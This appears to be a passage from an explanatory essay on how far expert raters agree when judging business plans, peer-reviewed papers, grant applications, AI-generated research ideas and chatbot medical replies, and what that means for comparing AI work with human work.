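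McKenzie and Sansone separately tested whether plan scores could identify the very best firms, rather than rank all of them. The top tenth of plans by score contained 13% to 16% of the firms that ended up in the top tenth for employment or profits, compared with 10% for random choice. Among non-winners, the firms with the best scores together earned about twice as much profit as randomly chosen firms, but among winners they earned less. Each comparison involved picking about 21 firms from 210, so the uncertainty is large.

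When a few very large successes matter most, averaging may also discard useful information in the spread of judges' ratings. Scott and colleagues cite research on venture-backed companies in which 6% of the companies produced half of the total return. An investor might reasonably prefer a plan that half the judges love and half dislike to one that everybody finds acceptable. *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success*, a study of venture competitions, reports a pattern consistent with this.

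### Why strategy is hard to rate

If averaging can't explain most of the gap between scores and outcomes, the judges may have overlooked signs of a good business, or there may have been few signs to find. McKenzie and Sansone's data suggest both. An abstract reasoning test correctly predicted whether a firm would be operating for 67% of non-winning firms. Judges' scores did no better than predicting the same outcome for every firm, which was right 59% of the time. But machine-learning methods given 566 pieces of information about each applicant did no better than the reasoning test at predicting survival, and they explained little of the variation in sales or profits.

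McKenzie and Sansone also considered several possible explanations for the judges' poor predictions. The judges did not know the applicants' age or sex, both of which helped to predict success, but statistical models without that information still did better than the judges. Low scores did not predict failure either, so the judges' difficulty was not limited to telling the good plans apart.

Chance played a large part in the results. The organizers chose 720 of the 1,200 winners by lottery from the semi-finalist plans. McKenzie's earlier analysis of that lottery found that winning increased survival, sales, profits and employment, so two entrepreneurs with equally good plans could have very different results because of the draw. Chance events involving competitors, illness and the economy have similar effects on businesses outside competitions, but nobody records them.

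Good reasoning can also precede a bad result. Suppose one analyst's memos recommend product launches that have a 70% chance of success, and another's recommend launches with a 50% chance. If we compare one launch from each, there is only a 35% chance that the better analyst's succeeds and the other's fails. The reverse happens 15% of the time, and half the time both launches have the same result. A study would need about 90 launches from each analyst to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few strategists make that many comparable recommendations in a career.

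The results also arrive late. The Nigerian plans covered three years, and some of the MIT ventures were still at an intermediate stage when Scott and colleagues collected their data. Csaszar and colleagues list delayed and noisy feedback among the features that make strategic decisions difficult. Such feedback also makes the decisions difficult to rate, because experts who misjudge a plan may never find out and so have little opportunity to improve.

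A poor outcome is therefore weak evidence against a memo, and raters have good reason to assess the reasoning instead. But their scores then need a check other than the outcome. If experts neither agree closely about the reasoning nor predict outcomes, a high score mainly shows that the memo appeals to those experts.

### Plans written by AI

Csaszar and colleagues measured this kind of appeal in their main experiment with AI-written plans. They took ten plans from applicants to a European accelerator, a program that gives start-ups money and mentoring. The accelerator had accepted five and rejected five. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model already dated in 2024, wrote the rest of each plan from the entrepreneur's description of the problem. The researchers selected AI versions close in length to the originals and used AI to correct spelling and grammar in the human versions.

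They then recruited 250 evaluators online, all with some investing experience. Each evaluator scored ten plans without knowing who or what had written them, and saw either the human or the AI version of each at random. This produced 2,500 ratings, or about 125 for each version.

The AI versions scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen rating of an AI version would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human version about 54% of the time. Evaluators were also five percentage points more likely to recommend an AI version for the accelerator. The advantage was 0.23 standard deviations for both writing quality and the execution plan, but 0.02 for innovation.

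The average combines an AI advantage of 0.29 standard deviations over plans that the accelerator had rejected with no advantage over those it had accepted. The accelerator accepted 27 of its 309 applicants, so if these ten plans are typical, the AI would have an advantage of about 0.26 standard deviations over the average applicant and none over the accepted ones. The researchers' choice of comparison plans therefore affects whether the AI appears better than entrepreneurs or as good as the better ones.

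Csaszar and colleagues do not report how closely these 250 evaluators agreed, but random error matters little with so many ratings. Even if a single rater's reliability were .25, the average of 125 ratings would have a reliability of .98. The small number of plans is a greater weakness, because extra evaluators cannot make up for having only ten business problems.

Csaszar and colleagues support the claim that the ratings were informative by noting that the evaluators scored the accepted human plans about 0.6 standard deviations above the rejected ones. The accelerator's staff had made their decisions separately, so this gap is evidence that the two groups tended to agree. It doesn't show that either group could predict success, and the experiment did not follow the businesses.

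### AI as a judge of plans

Csaszar and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score the 138 competition plans. Its scores correlated at .52 with the average of the human judges' scores. The researchers compare the corresponding intraclass correlation of .51 with the .25 between individual investors, and conclude that the AI was more consistent with investors than the investors were with each other.

Comparing .51 with .25 favours the AI, because the AI was measured against a panel's average, which is less noisy than one investor's score. With about four judges per plan, we would expect a single investor to correlate with a separate panel's average at about .38, and two separate panels' averages to correlate at about .57. The AI, whose scores were themselves averages of three attempts, therefore did better than a typical single investor and nearly as well as a second panel. This is still impressive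 for such an old model, but its lead over a single investor is smaller than the difference between .51 and .25.

Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) examined rankings more directly in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*. They used 60 business models generated by AI and 60 that people had entered in a competition. Human experts and several AI models judged which of two business models from the same industry was more likely to succeed.

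Single AI judgments were unreliable. *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that when the two options swapped places, models made the same choice 29.9% to 80.9% of the time, depending on the model and the instructions. Random choices would match half the time, so at the lowest rate the order often determined the answer.

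Doshi and colleagues combined judgments from many AI models, instructions and assumed roles. The combined judgments correlated with the experts' at about .67 in both sets. The top business model in the combined AI ranking was also the experts' top choice in five of ten industries in one set and four of ten in the other. With six business models per industry, random choice would match the experts in one or two industries.

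As with essay marks, noise in the human judgments limits how closely an AI can match them, and the Institute's account gives no measure of how closely the experts agreed. If their combined ranking had a reliability of .57, like a panel of four investors, the limit would be .76, and the AI's .67 would be close to it. If the reliability were .90, the limit would be .95, and .67 would be further below it. Either way, the AI was judged against the experts' opinion, and the Nigerian and MIT results suggest that an AI could match that opinion well and still be poor at predicting which businesses succeed.

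### The consultants' experiment

The best-known test of AI in strategy work measured people using AI rather than AI working alone. In 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave realistic assignments to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some used GPT-4, and some used GPT-4 after an introduction to writing prompts. About half worked on 18 tasks about developing new products. The others analyzed a business problem that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong. The researchers had determined a correct answer to this problem.

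The journal version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* gives these averages:

| Result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New products: quality | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Business problem: correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Business problem: rated coherence and quality | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a summary of the working paper, states that three human graders scored each answer to the product tasks from 1 to 10. It reports effects of AI of 0.87 standard deviations without the introduction and 0.96 with it. The averages and standard deviations in the journal version imply much larger effects, of about 2.4 and 3.0. The figures probably differ because the smaller ones use the variation between single answers, while the larger ones use the variation between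 consultants' averages over many tasks, which is much narrower. Readers comparing effect sizes across studies need to know which kind of variation each study used.

The published averages do not show how much the graders agreed with each other. Each group had well over a hundred consultants, so ordinary disagreement between graders is very unlikely to have produced a gap of 1.3 points. However, a shared preference among graders, such as for GPT-4's fluent style, could have contributed to it.

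On the business problem, consultants who used AI were less likely to reach the correct answer, but graders gave their work higher marks for coherence and quality. The increase was about 0.5 standard deviations for GPT-4 alone and 0.8 for GPT-4 with the introduction. The graders were not necessarily wrong, because an incorrect recommendation can be coherent and well argued.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, so none of these results shows how well current AI writes strategy. Few studies seem to have had experts rate strategy or policy documents by newer systems, apart from the business documents in GDPval. The finding about graders may be less dated than the finding about GPT-4, since it concerns how people respond to a persuasive argument with a wrong conclusion. The researchers detected the problem only because they had an answer key. From the ratings alone, they would have concluded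 that AI improved the consultants' work on both assignments.

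## Research ideas and papers under peer review

Like judges of business plans, scientists who review papers and grant applications have no answer key. But in a few peer review experiments, separate groups of experts judged the same work independently, which shows directly how often the verdict depends on who reviews it.

### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) is a leading machine learning conference. In 2014 its program chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, sent about 10% of the submissions to two separate committees, an experiment they revisit in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger version of the experiment from 2021. In both years each committee had its own reviewers, normally at least three per paper, and its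 own area chair, who oversaw the reviews and recommended a decision.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers sent to two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Split decisions expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

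The chance figures assume that each committee picks papers at random at its usual acceptance rate. Two committees that each accept 22.7% of papers this way would disagree on 2 × .227 × .773, or 35.1%, of them. The real committees disagreed about a third less often than chance in both years, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly one third.

A second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first one accepted. This is consistent with a 23% disagreement rate across all papers, because committees reject most papers and agree about many of the rejections. In 2021, a paper rejected by one committee had only a 15% chance of being accepted by the other.

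The 2021 disagreement rate may be slightly too low because it counts 118 withdrawn papers as agreements. Authors withdrew these papers after seeing their first reviews, and both committees would probably have rejected most of them, but neither made a decision. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers, compared with the 38.7% expected by chance. But some authors replied in detail only to the more favourable set of reviewers, which may have increased disagreement.

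The committees agreed least about which papers were best. They could recommend a paper for a talk or a "spotlight" instead of an ordinary poster. One set of committees chose 29 papers for these honours and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Because the honours are rare, the two sets still gave matching verdicts on 95% of papers, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about .08. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions.

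Cortes and Lawrence split the variance in about 6,000 review scores from 2014 into three parts. Differences between papers accounted for 1.28, differences in reviewers' harshness for 0.24, and reviewers' individual opinions of particular papers for 1.27. After correction for harshness, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share, so the reliability of a single reviewer's score is 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or .50.

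Cortes and Lawrence regard this as consistent with the correlation of .55 between the two committees' average scores. However, by the Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of .50 for one reviewer implies .75 for the average of three, while a correlation of .55 between such averages implies only .29 for one reviewer. The .50 may be too high because reviewers of the same paper could have influenced each other. The .29 seems the safer estimate because it comes from separate committees, and it is close to the .25 for start-up investors.

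After the 2021 decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues took the 203 papers on which the two committees had disagreed and showed chairs the other committee's reviews. They received responses about 99 of the papers. In 48% of the responses, chairs called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some disagreements were real disputes about the value of a contribution. In others, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work.

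Closer agreement would not necessarily mean better decisions. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees could agree perfectly by judging each paper on its number of references. They therefore checked how many citations the 2014 papers had seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations (.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was .22. Citations are a crude measure of quality, and the accepted papers covered a narrower range of scores. Still, reviewers seem to have been better at recognizing weak papers than at ranking good ones, and comparisons between AI and experts mostly involve good work.

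### Grant applications

Reviewers of grant applications judge research that nobody has done yet. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), following the agency's procedure. The reviewers showed no agreement about the applications' quality, and the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. The estimated single-rater reliability was zero, with a 95% confidence interval that reached .14. Erosheva and colleagues criticized this study for its narrow range of quality, since all 25 applications had won funding on their first or second submission.

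Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, collected many more reviews of each application, an average of 26. Their 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, half of which were early versions that the NIH had rejected before funding revised versions. Using generalizability theory, Forscher and colleagues estimated that the average of three reviewers had a reliability of .2 and that it would take 12 reviewers to reach .5.

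Both figures imply a single-rater reliability of about .08, far below the .34 that Erosheva and colleagues found across the full range of NIH applications. If a narrower range alone explained the gap, the variance in quality among the 48 proposals would have to be about a sixth of that among all applications. That is possible, but it seems a large reduction for a set in which half the proposals had initially failed.

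Reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator. Forscher and colleagues suggest that the reviewers may have been counting earlier grants and publications, which is easy to do consistently but may be of little help in judging the new project.

Part of the disagreement came from how reviewers turned criticisms into numbers. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes a member of Pier's team, who said that each reviewer was internally consistent but that reviewers differed in how they translated the number of weaknesses into a score. Greater expertise may not fix this. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones, and pairs with more expertise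 did no better. Agreement was lower for the top-scoring applications partly because the funding cutoff was close to their scores.

Discussing grant applications brought reviewers closer to agreement with their own panel, but not with other panels. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of .08 for individual reviewers' scores. After discussion, alpha was .67 within panels but −.05 between them. Agreement among raters who have conferred is therefore weak evidence that a new group would reach the same verdict.

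### AI research ideas before and after the experiments

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto compared research ideas written for the study by 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) with ideas from an AI agent. The agent generated about 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. Then 79 NLP researchers rated ideas from both sources without knowing which came from AI. They judged the AI ideas significantly more novel than the human ones and slightly less feasible.

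The reviewers agreed only a little about individual ideas. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups and checked whether both groups placed the same ideas near the top and bottom. The groups agreed about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The novelty result could still be statistically significant because it averages over many reviews.

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) describes what happened when 43 researchers carried out ideas from this kind of comparison. The organizers assigned each researcher an idea at random. The researchers ran the experiments and wrote short papers about them, which other experts reviewed blind. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how the average scores changed between the first review and the second:

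| Rating | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the experiments, reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 6.00 for effectiveness and the human ideas 4.83. Afterwards, the AI ideas averaged 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78. The human ideas' final lead was not statistically significant, but the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four ratings.

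The AI ideas probably lost almost 2 points as a group because the first reviewers shared a tendency to overrate them. Rater noise does not easily explain the drop, because it would largely cancel out in the averages.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* reports that the follow-up study ruled out the possibility that scores fell because the researchers who carried out the ideas spoiled them by changing them. Reviewers may apply stricter standards to finished work, which would help explain why the human ideas' overall score fell too, but not why the AI ideas' score fell further.

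The main difference was probably that reviewers of the finished papers could look at results, while reviewers of the ideas had to guess whether they would work. Reviewers apparently guessed too favourably about the AI ideas. The fall in novelty scores is more surprising, since running an experiment doesn't make an idea less new. Reviewers may have recognized earlier work once they saw the method in full, or disappointing results may have lowered their opinion of everything else.

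The ideas came from a 2024 system, so they are poor evidence of what AI can propose now. But the results are a reason to be cautious about any rating of a plan that hasn't been carried out, including a strategy memo. Such a rating measures how promising the plan looks, and reviewers may overestimate promise more for AI plans than for human ones.

### Experts' verdicts on the reviews

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had experts assess reviews instead of papers. The 45 scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms taken from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They decided whether each criticism was correct and, if it was, whether it was significant and then whether it had enough evidence behind it.

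On average, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's points passed all three tests with the highest marks, compared with 48.2% for the human reviewer whom the scientists rated best on each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did not differ significantly from the best human. All three models, which newer ones have since replaced, made correct points less often than the best human reviewers (82% to 86%, against 92%), but scientists rated the models' correct points as more significant.

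These percentages favour short reviews. Kim and colleagues told the AI reviewers to list at most five major problems, while human reviewers could include as many minor ones as they liked. If we count fully positive assessments instead, the best human reviewers received 544 and GPT-5.2 received 259. The scientists also knew which reviews came from AI.

For 27 of the papers, a second scientist repeated the assessment. The two scientists agreed 84.7% of the time on whether the human reviewers' points were correct, but Cohen's kappa was .12 and Gwet's AC1 was .81. The two coefficients differ so much because the scientists called most points correct, 90.4% on average. In the published counts for 568 points, both scientists called 470 correct and 11 incorrect, and they split on 87.

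| Measure | Agreement expected by chance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Ignored | 481 / 568 | 84.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | .904² + .096² = .826 | (.847 − .826) / (1 − .826) | .12 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2 × .904 × .096 = .174 | (.847 − .174) / (1 − .174) | .81 |

Kappa is based on the assumption that scientists who guessed would still say "correct" nine times out of ten, and would therefore agree on 83% of points without reading them. The real scientists agreed only slightly more often. AC1 is based on the assumption that such lopsided verdicts involve little guessing, so it subtracts much less for chance agreement.

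The 84.7% is the best measure of how often a second scientist would give the same verdict on a point. AC1 is useful for measuring whether the verdicts are consistent overall, provided we accept that nearly all the points really are correct and that the scientists recognized this. Kappa is the best of the three for measuring whether scientists can tell the incorrect points from the correct ones, and here they barely could. When one scientist called a point correct, the other agreed 92% of the time, compared with only 20% when one called a point incorrect.

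Kim and colleagues use AC1 as their main chance-corrected measure because the verdicts are so lopsided. But their finding that AI reviewers make more mistakes depends on the points judged incorrect, so the low kappa matters. It is less of a concern for the AI reviews, because the scientists agreed much better about the AI's mistakes than about the humans'. Of 340 AI points, both scientists called 25 incorrect and they split on 42. On one scientist's verdict, 13.5% of AI points and 9.6% of human points are incorrect. If both scientists have to agree, the figures fall to 7.4% and 1.9%, which makes the AI reviewers look worse relative to the humans.

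The instructions may explain many of the split verdicts. Scientists had to mark a point as incorrect if they doubted it even slightly or found it unclear, and they had no training session to agree on how much doubt was enough.

### Disagreement as a difference in priorities

Reviewers can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Registered report protocol*, the plan for a large study of grant reviews, argues that some disagreement is desirable because reviewers bring different expertise. A funder might choose a statistician and a clinician because they notice different things.

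In the *Nature*-family reviews, human reviewers mostly noticed different real problems. Only about 26% of the points in one human review had a close match in another human review of the same paper, yet scientists judged most of the points correct, from 79% for the lowest-rated reviewers to 92% for the highest-rated. The AI reviewers were much more alike. Of the pairs of points from two different models, 21% made the same criticism, compared with 3% for two humans. A panel of AI reviewers would therefore look more consistent than a human panel, partly because its criticisms would be less varied.

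After correcting for chance, scientists agreed more about whether a human reviewer's point was significant (a kappa of .34) than about whether it was correct. Their raw agreement was lower on significance (60%, compared with 85% on correctness), but that question had three possible answers and a more even spread of verdicts, so they were less likely to agree by chance.

The NeurIPS chairs surveyed authors and found that co-authors ranking their joint papers disagreed on which was better about a third of the time. The co-authors presumably knew the papers equally well, so careless reading is an unlikely explanation. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers give different weights to qualities such as rigour, originality and clarity when they combine them into one score. They propose scoring each quality separately and letting the program committee set the weights. They also warn against pursuing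 consistency for its own sake, because reviewers who shared a misconception would consistently reject the same kind of paper.

Differences in priorities can't explain every disagreement, because a committee that overlooks an incorrect proof has made a mistake. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) carried out the study planned in the protocol, using 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Most of the effects they found for reviewers' similarity, experience, expertise and other factors were small. We would expect larger effects if differences in background were the main source of disagreement, although these characteristics are only a rough guide to what a reviewer values.

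A more direct test would have reviewers score the same work again after they had forgotten their first score. Their disagreements would recur if they came from stable priorities rather than random error. None of these experiments did this, so the share of disagreement that reflects legitimate priorities remains unknown.

How to interpret ratings of AI work depends on why experts disagree. A larger panel can reduce random error, but if experts value different things, one panel could prefer the AI's work while another equally qualified panel could reasonably prefer the human's.

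## Clinicians rating chatbot answers, with and without a rubric

Medicine is a good field for testing how much of experts' disagreement comes from different priorities. Clinicians share long training and published guidelines, and researchers now ask them to judge large numbers of chatbot replies. In some studies, clinicians score each reply on broad scales, such as empathy. In others, they judge only whether the reply meets each criterion on a specific list.

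### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, used broad scales. They wrote 90 messages that people with mental health problems might send to a chatbot, varying how severe the problem was and how directly the person described it. Four AI models each answered every message, producing 360 replies.

Three certified psychiatrists rated all the replies without knowing which model wrote them. Rater A (4 years of clinical experience) treats children and adolescents, B (13 years) treats adults, and C (8 years) treats both. They first spent 90 minutes practising together, then worked alone. Each of the eight scales ran from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with a written description of every point.

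| Scale | Single-rater ICC | Krippendorff's alpha | A's average | B's average | C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | .087 | −.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | .161 | −.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | .186 | −.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | .204 | .067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | .204 | −.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
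| Relevance | .256 | .062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | .274 | .131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | .295 | .209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

All of these ICCs are poor by the usual rule of thumb. With the eight scales pooled, the ICC was .269 for one psychiatrist and .525 for the average of three. The pooled ICC is higher than the average of the eight separate ones (.21), probably because it also counts the psychiatrists' agreement that some scales deserve higher marks than others. Most average ratings are close to 4, so a narrow range of quality may have contributed to the low ICCs.

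Jafari and colleagues report that raters disagreed most about the most serious risks. Ratings typically differed from the panel's average by about 0.60 points for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and by about 0.57 for those that risked supporting self-harm or going along with delusions. For the other six kinds of risk, the typical difference was between 0.46 and 0.50, and it was lowest for ADHD.

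The difference between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant, but it was only 0.14 points on a five-point scale, and each kind of risk had 36 replies. Raters also have less room to disagree when scores are near the top of the scale, so if the models handled ADHD uniformly well, disagreement would be lower there whatever the stakes. The finding seems plausible, but it is weaker evidence than the low overall reliability.

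### What a negative alpha means

Krippendorff's alpha is negative when raters disagree more than they would if their ratings were paired at random from everyone's combined scores. Suppose one psychiatrist gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2. Their ratings of the same reply always differ by 2 points, but two ratings drawn at random from the combined scores come from the same psychiatrist about half the time, and then they don't differ. Observed disagreement is therefore about twice the expected amount. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, so here it is about −1.

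Something similar happened on the boundaries scale, where rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, while A gave 3s, 4s and 5s. Jafari and colleagues interpret the alpha of −.203 to mean that when one rater scored a reply high, the others systematically scored it low. That is true if they mean the general level of the scores, but the psychiatrists did not rank the replies in opposite orders. The ICC for the same ratings is slightly above zero, which suggests that they tended, very weakly, to favour the same replies. The other three negative alphas are too close to zero to distinguish from chance agreement.

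### Different principles or noise

After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Rater A first asked of any reply, "could this hurt someone?" Rater B cared most whether the reply would encourage the person to seek help, and thought a safe but cold answer could drive them away. Rater C emphasized the person's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot can't know.

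The interviews show why the experts scored boundaries differently. C gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, which few replies did. A was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to offer therapy. Both positions are reasonable. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled and that averaging the scores produces a position none of the experts holds.

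On the boundaries scale, the gap of 1.69 points between two averages over 360 replies is too large to be random error. C also gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A gave a 4, but this supporting evidence is weaker than it looks because C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies. We would expect about 157 such cases even if the two sets of scores were unrelated.

The wording of the scale also contributed to the disagreement. It describes a 2 as a reply that gives no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, so a reply with only the first fault has no obvious score. If the psychiatrists had instead recorded whether each reply said it came from an AI and whether it recommended professional care, they might have agreed on nearly every answer. They would still have disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer matters, but that would have been one dispute about a standard instead of hundreds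 of conflicting scores.

The evidence for principled disagreement is much weaker on the other scales. On active listening, the ICC was only .295, even though the three psychiatrists' average scores were within 0.4 points of each other. Differences in harshness can therefore explain only a small part of the disagreement, which was mostly about particular replies. The psychiatrists may have applied different principles consistently or scored somewhat erratically. Nobody rated a reply twice, so it's impossible to tell which from the data.

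Jafari and colleagues' interpretation of C's scores also conflicts with the published descriptions of the harm scales. They argue that the scores fit a single philosophy, because C found the replies both the least adequate and the most harmful. But a 5 on the harm scales means no foreseeable harm, and C gave the highest scores. By that definition, C thought the replies were the least harmful, and B, not the safety-minded A, was the most worried about harm. If C meant high scores to signal danger, C used the scales backwards, and some of the disagreement about harm was a mistake.

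The interviews can't settle this, because people can usually find a principle to explain a score they have already given. Each of the three raters also represents a different clinical philosophy, so we can't tell whether C's standard is common among culturally oriented psychiatrists or peculiar to C. A study with ten psychiatrists of each orientation could show which, especially if they stated their principles beforehand and rated some replies twice.

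Jafari and colleagues present their results as proof that such disagreement exists, and say that other panels need to replicate it. Still, their scores for boundaries show how much the choice of experts can matter. The panel's average was 3.16, but it would have been 3.73 if a second rater like A had replaced C, and 2.60 if a second rater like C had replaced A. Adding raters would make the average more stable only if the researchers had first decided what mix of psychiatrists it should represent.

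### Two experts and a small difference

A small study of AI-written lung cancer research plans shows how low agreement between raters affects a comparison of AI systems. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI does better work with access to a package of research procedures and analysis tools. The researchers work for the company behind the package. They asked every system to plan how to use public gene activity data to predict which patients would respond to immunotherapy.

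Two experts scored 21 outputs from 1 to 7 without knowing how they had been produced. The 12 outputs made with the package averaged 5.50 and the 9 made without it averaged 5.11, a difference of 0.39 points. The experts' scores for the same output differed by 0.67 points on average, and the single-rater intraclass correlation (ICC) was −.15. Yao and colleagues explain that a small sample can produce a negative ICC when the works differ little compared with how much the raters disagree. The scores therefore provide no evidence that the experts could tell which outputs were better.

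A difference of 0.39 points can be detectable despite disagreement of 0.67 points, because the 0.67 describes single outputs, while the 0.39 compares averages over several outputs, which are less noisy. The confidence interval for the difference is more informative. It runs from −0.04 to 0.90, so the benefit could be zero or large. If the true difference is 0.39 and scores vary as much as they did here, the researchers would need about 30 outputs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting it. Those outputs should also cover more than one research task, since a package that helps with this one might not help with others.

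### Checking one criterion at a time

OpenAI's HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces broad scales with a list of criteria for each conversation. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese test, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, a median of 11 per conversation. The criteria cover such things as facts to include and technical jargon to avoid, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

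Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and a grader decides only whether the reply meets it. The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available. Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever, and the criteria award 8 points for advising urgent care and 5 for asking the baby's age, but deduct 4 for recommending aspirin. A reply that advises urgent care and recommends aspirin without asking the baby's age scores (8 − 4) / 13, or 31%. The grader is an AI model, GPT-4.1, because physicians could not check so many criteria for every new system.

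To test the grader, OpenAI also had physicians judge whether replies met 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. OpenAI put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%, which seems to come from a measure that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met". By simple counting, physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases.

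But 77% of all verdicts were "met", so two physicians guessing at that rate would agree on .77² + .23², or 65%, of cases. Nearly all cases had exactly two physicians, so the chance-corrected agreement is about (.775 − .646) / (1 − .646), or .36.

Borgohain and Mariathas also split the variation in the verdicts into its sources. Differences between criteria made up 15.8% and differences in physicians' strictness 2.4%. They attribute the remaining 81.8% to physicians' reactions to particular cases and to random error. But their model has no term for the case itself, so the 81.8% must also include differences between replies that the physicians agreed about. The agreement figure makes it possible to estimate that part:

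| Source of variation in the verdicts | Share |
|---|---|
| Replies meet some criteria more often than others | 16% |
| Some replies meet a given criterion better than others, and physicians agree which | about 21% |
| Some physicians are stricter than others | 2% |
| Physicians disagree about a particular reply, or judge it erratically | about 61% |

Readers usually want the result in the second row. Within a typical criterion, the single-rater reliability is about 21 / (21 + 2 + 61), or .25. The psychiatrists' average for a single scale was .21. Pooling gives .36 for the physicians and .27 for the psychiatrists. The comparison is rough, because the topics differ and a yes-or-no verdict carries less information than a score from 1 to 5. Broad scales can also produce higher agreement than they did among the psychiatrists. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an ICC of .43 between clinicians who used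 such scales in MedHELM, a medical benchmark from Stanford.

So physicians did not agree closely on single verdicts even with these 34 criteria. Many of the criteria call for judgment, such as whether a reply hedged appropriately. Physicians may agree more on narrow factual criteria, such as whether a reply gave the right dose, but these verdicts don't cover the thousands of criteria written for individual conversations.

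One clear gain from the rubric is that graders' strictness accounts for only 2% of the variation, whereas it was the main source of disagreement on the psychiatrists' boundaries scale. A rubric also fixes how many points each quality is worth, so graders can't differ about that. There is some direct evidence that splitting up scales improves agreement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, reports that Mallinar and colleagues improved agreement significantly by breaking broad scales into yes-or-no questions.

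HealthBench also partly tests whether graders disagree because they hold different medical principles. Physicians had separately labelled some of the conversations by how much uncertainty they involved. Graders split on 13.4% of cases where the medical evidence was ambiguous, almost the same as the 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. They split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation left out relevant information or was unclear. If different medical principles caused most disagreements, we would expect graders to split more often where the evidence was ambiguous than where there was no uncertainty.

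Missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but it fits a remark by psychiatrist B, who had to picture the person receiving each reply and said, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Test designers can reduce this kind of disagreement by describing the patient more fully.

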